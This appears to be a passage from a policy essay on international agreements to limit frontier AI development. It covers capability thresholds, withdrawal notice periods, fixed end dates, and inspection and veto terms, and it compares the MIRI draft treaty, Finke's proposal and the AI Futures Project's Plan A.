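Fixed rules are risky when nobody knows where the threshold is, so most proposals allow the terms to change. A good trigger for a change must be measurable while there is still time to act. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines a company's research as largely automated if giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software researchers and engineers.

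This idea is clear, but an inspector could not easily test it. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as tools for communication, not as triggers for action. They also estimate that most of the safety practices needed by then take more than two years to prepare. A treaty that waited until then to require them would therefore be at least two years late.

Escape clauses are riskier in AI agreements near a capability threshold than in trade agreements, because a state that leaves for even a few months may not need to come back. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that these clauses can make trade agreements easier to sign and longer-lasting, provided that using them carries a penalty. A government facing an unexpected crisis can then suspend its obligations without destroying the whole agreement.

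*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how major arms control and environmental treaties end. None of the treaties specified what success would look like. Most let a dissatisfied member leave after giving notice, and several required it to cite "extraordinary events". The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and then withdrew in 2003.

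The North Korean reversal shows that a notice period can leave time for diplomacy, but it can also let a defector leave lawfully with a head start. Suppose two rival states each need six months of planning and hiring to restart their AI programmes at full speed. If one prepares in secret and then gives four months' notice, the other will still need two more months when the notice period ends. The first state gains this lead without exceeding the limit on training. Negotiators could count such preparations as a violation, or let both sides stay equally ready to restart, although staying ready would shorten breakout time for both.

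Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to build. This would give members time to react if an outside state began to catch up, but it is less reassuring against a member that already has data centres full of idle chips. Four months is also short by past standards, since about 72% of the 86 agreements studied by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau required longer notice.

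A fixed end date creates a similar problem. Finke proposes a five-year agreement and a new organisation that would use that time to work out when states could safely relax the limits. If members could not agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. But developers who expected it to end would use the final months to prepare for a race, and in the repeated games a known final round can undermine cooperation well before that round.

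Alternatively, the agreement could continue until the members jointly end it. That removes the obvious deadline, but a state with no lawful exit may cheat instead of leaving openly. A reasonable compromise would be to review the limits frequently, with no automatic expiry, and continue inspections throughout any notice period.

### Draft agreements compared

Finke's proposal and the MIRI draft treaty use computing limits, while "Plan A" from the AI Futures Project would let AI advance much further before a pause. The table follows Gan's description of Plan A.

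| | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where development stops | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Training above a computing limit, but algorithms can improve | At the level of top human experts, in 2035 |
| How long it lasts | Until the risks are under control, possibly decades | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Five years |
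| Main weakness near a threshold | Existing chips allow a quick breakout | The threshold can draw closer while everyone complies | The pause begins when AI is already very capable |

The MIRI draft deals most directly with the problem of not knowing where a threshold lies. Under its terms, a technical director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run above 10²² operations, and a suspected site would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal demand.

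Demanding a surprise inspection, however, requires consensus on a council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and see all the data that the treaty organisation collects. A veto would also look suspicious, but a rival could not tell from the veto alone how close a secret project was to success.

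Scher and colleagues would keep AI chips and rely on inspections and enforcement, accepting a much shorter breakout time than if the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed. After such destruction, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

Plan A includes many of the same checks, such as counting chips and auditing data centres. But its pause would last 60 months, about three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The pause would probably need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new computing power to hold that long. Gan finds that requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would also help, because it makes the agreement more valuable than a race. In the main example, however, this delays the end of cooperation only from about month 19 to month 25.
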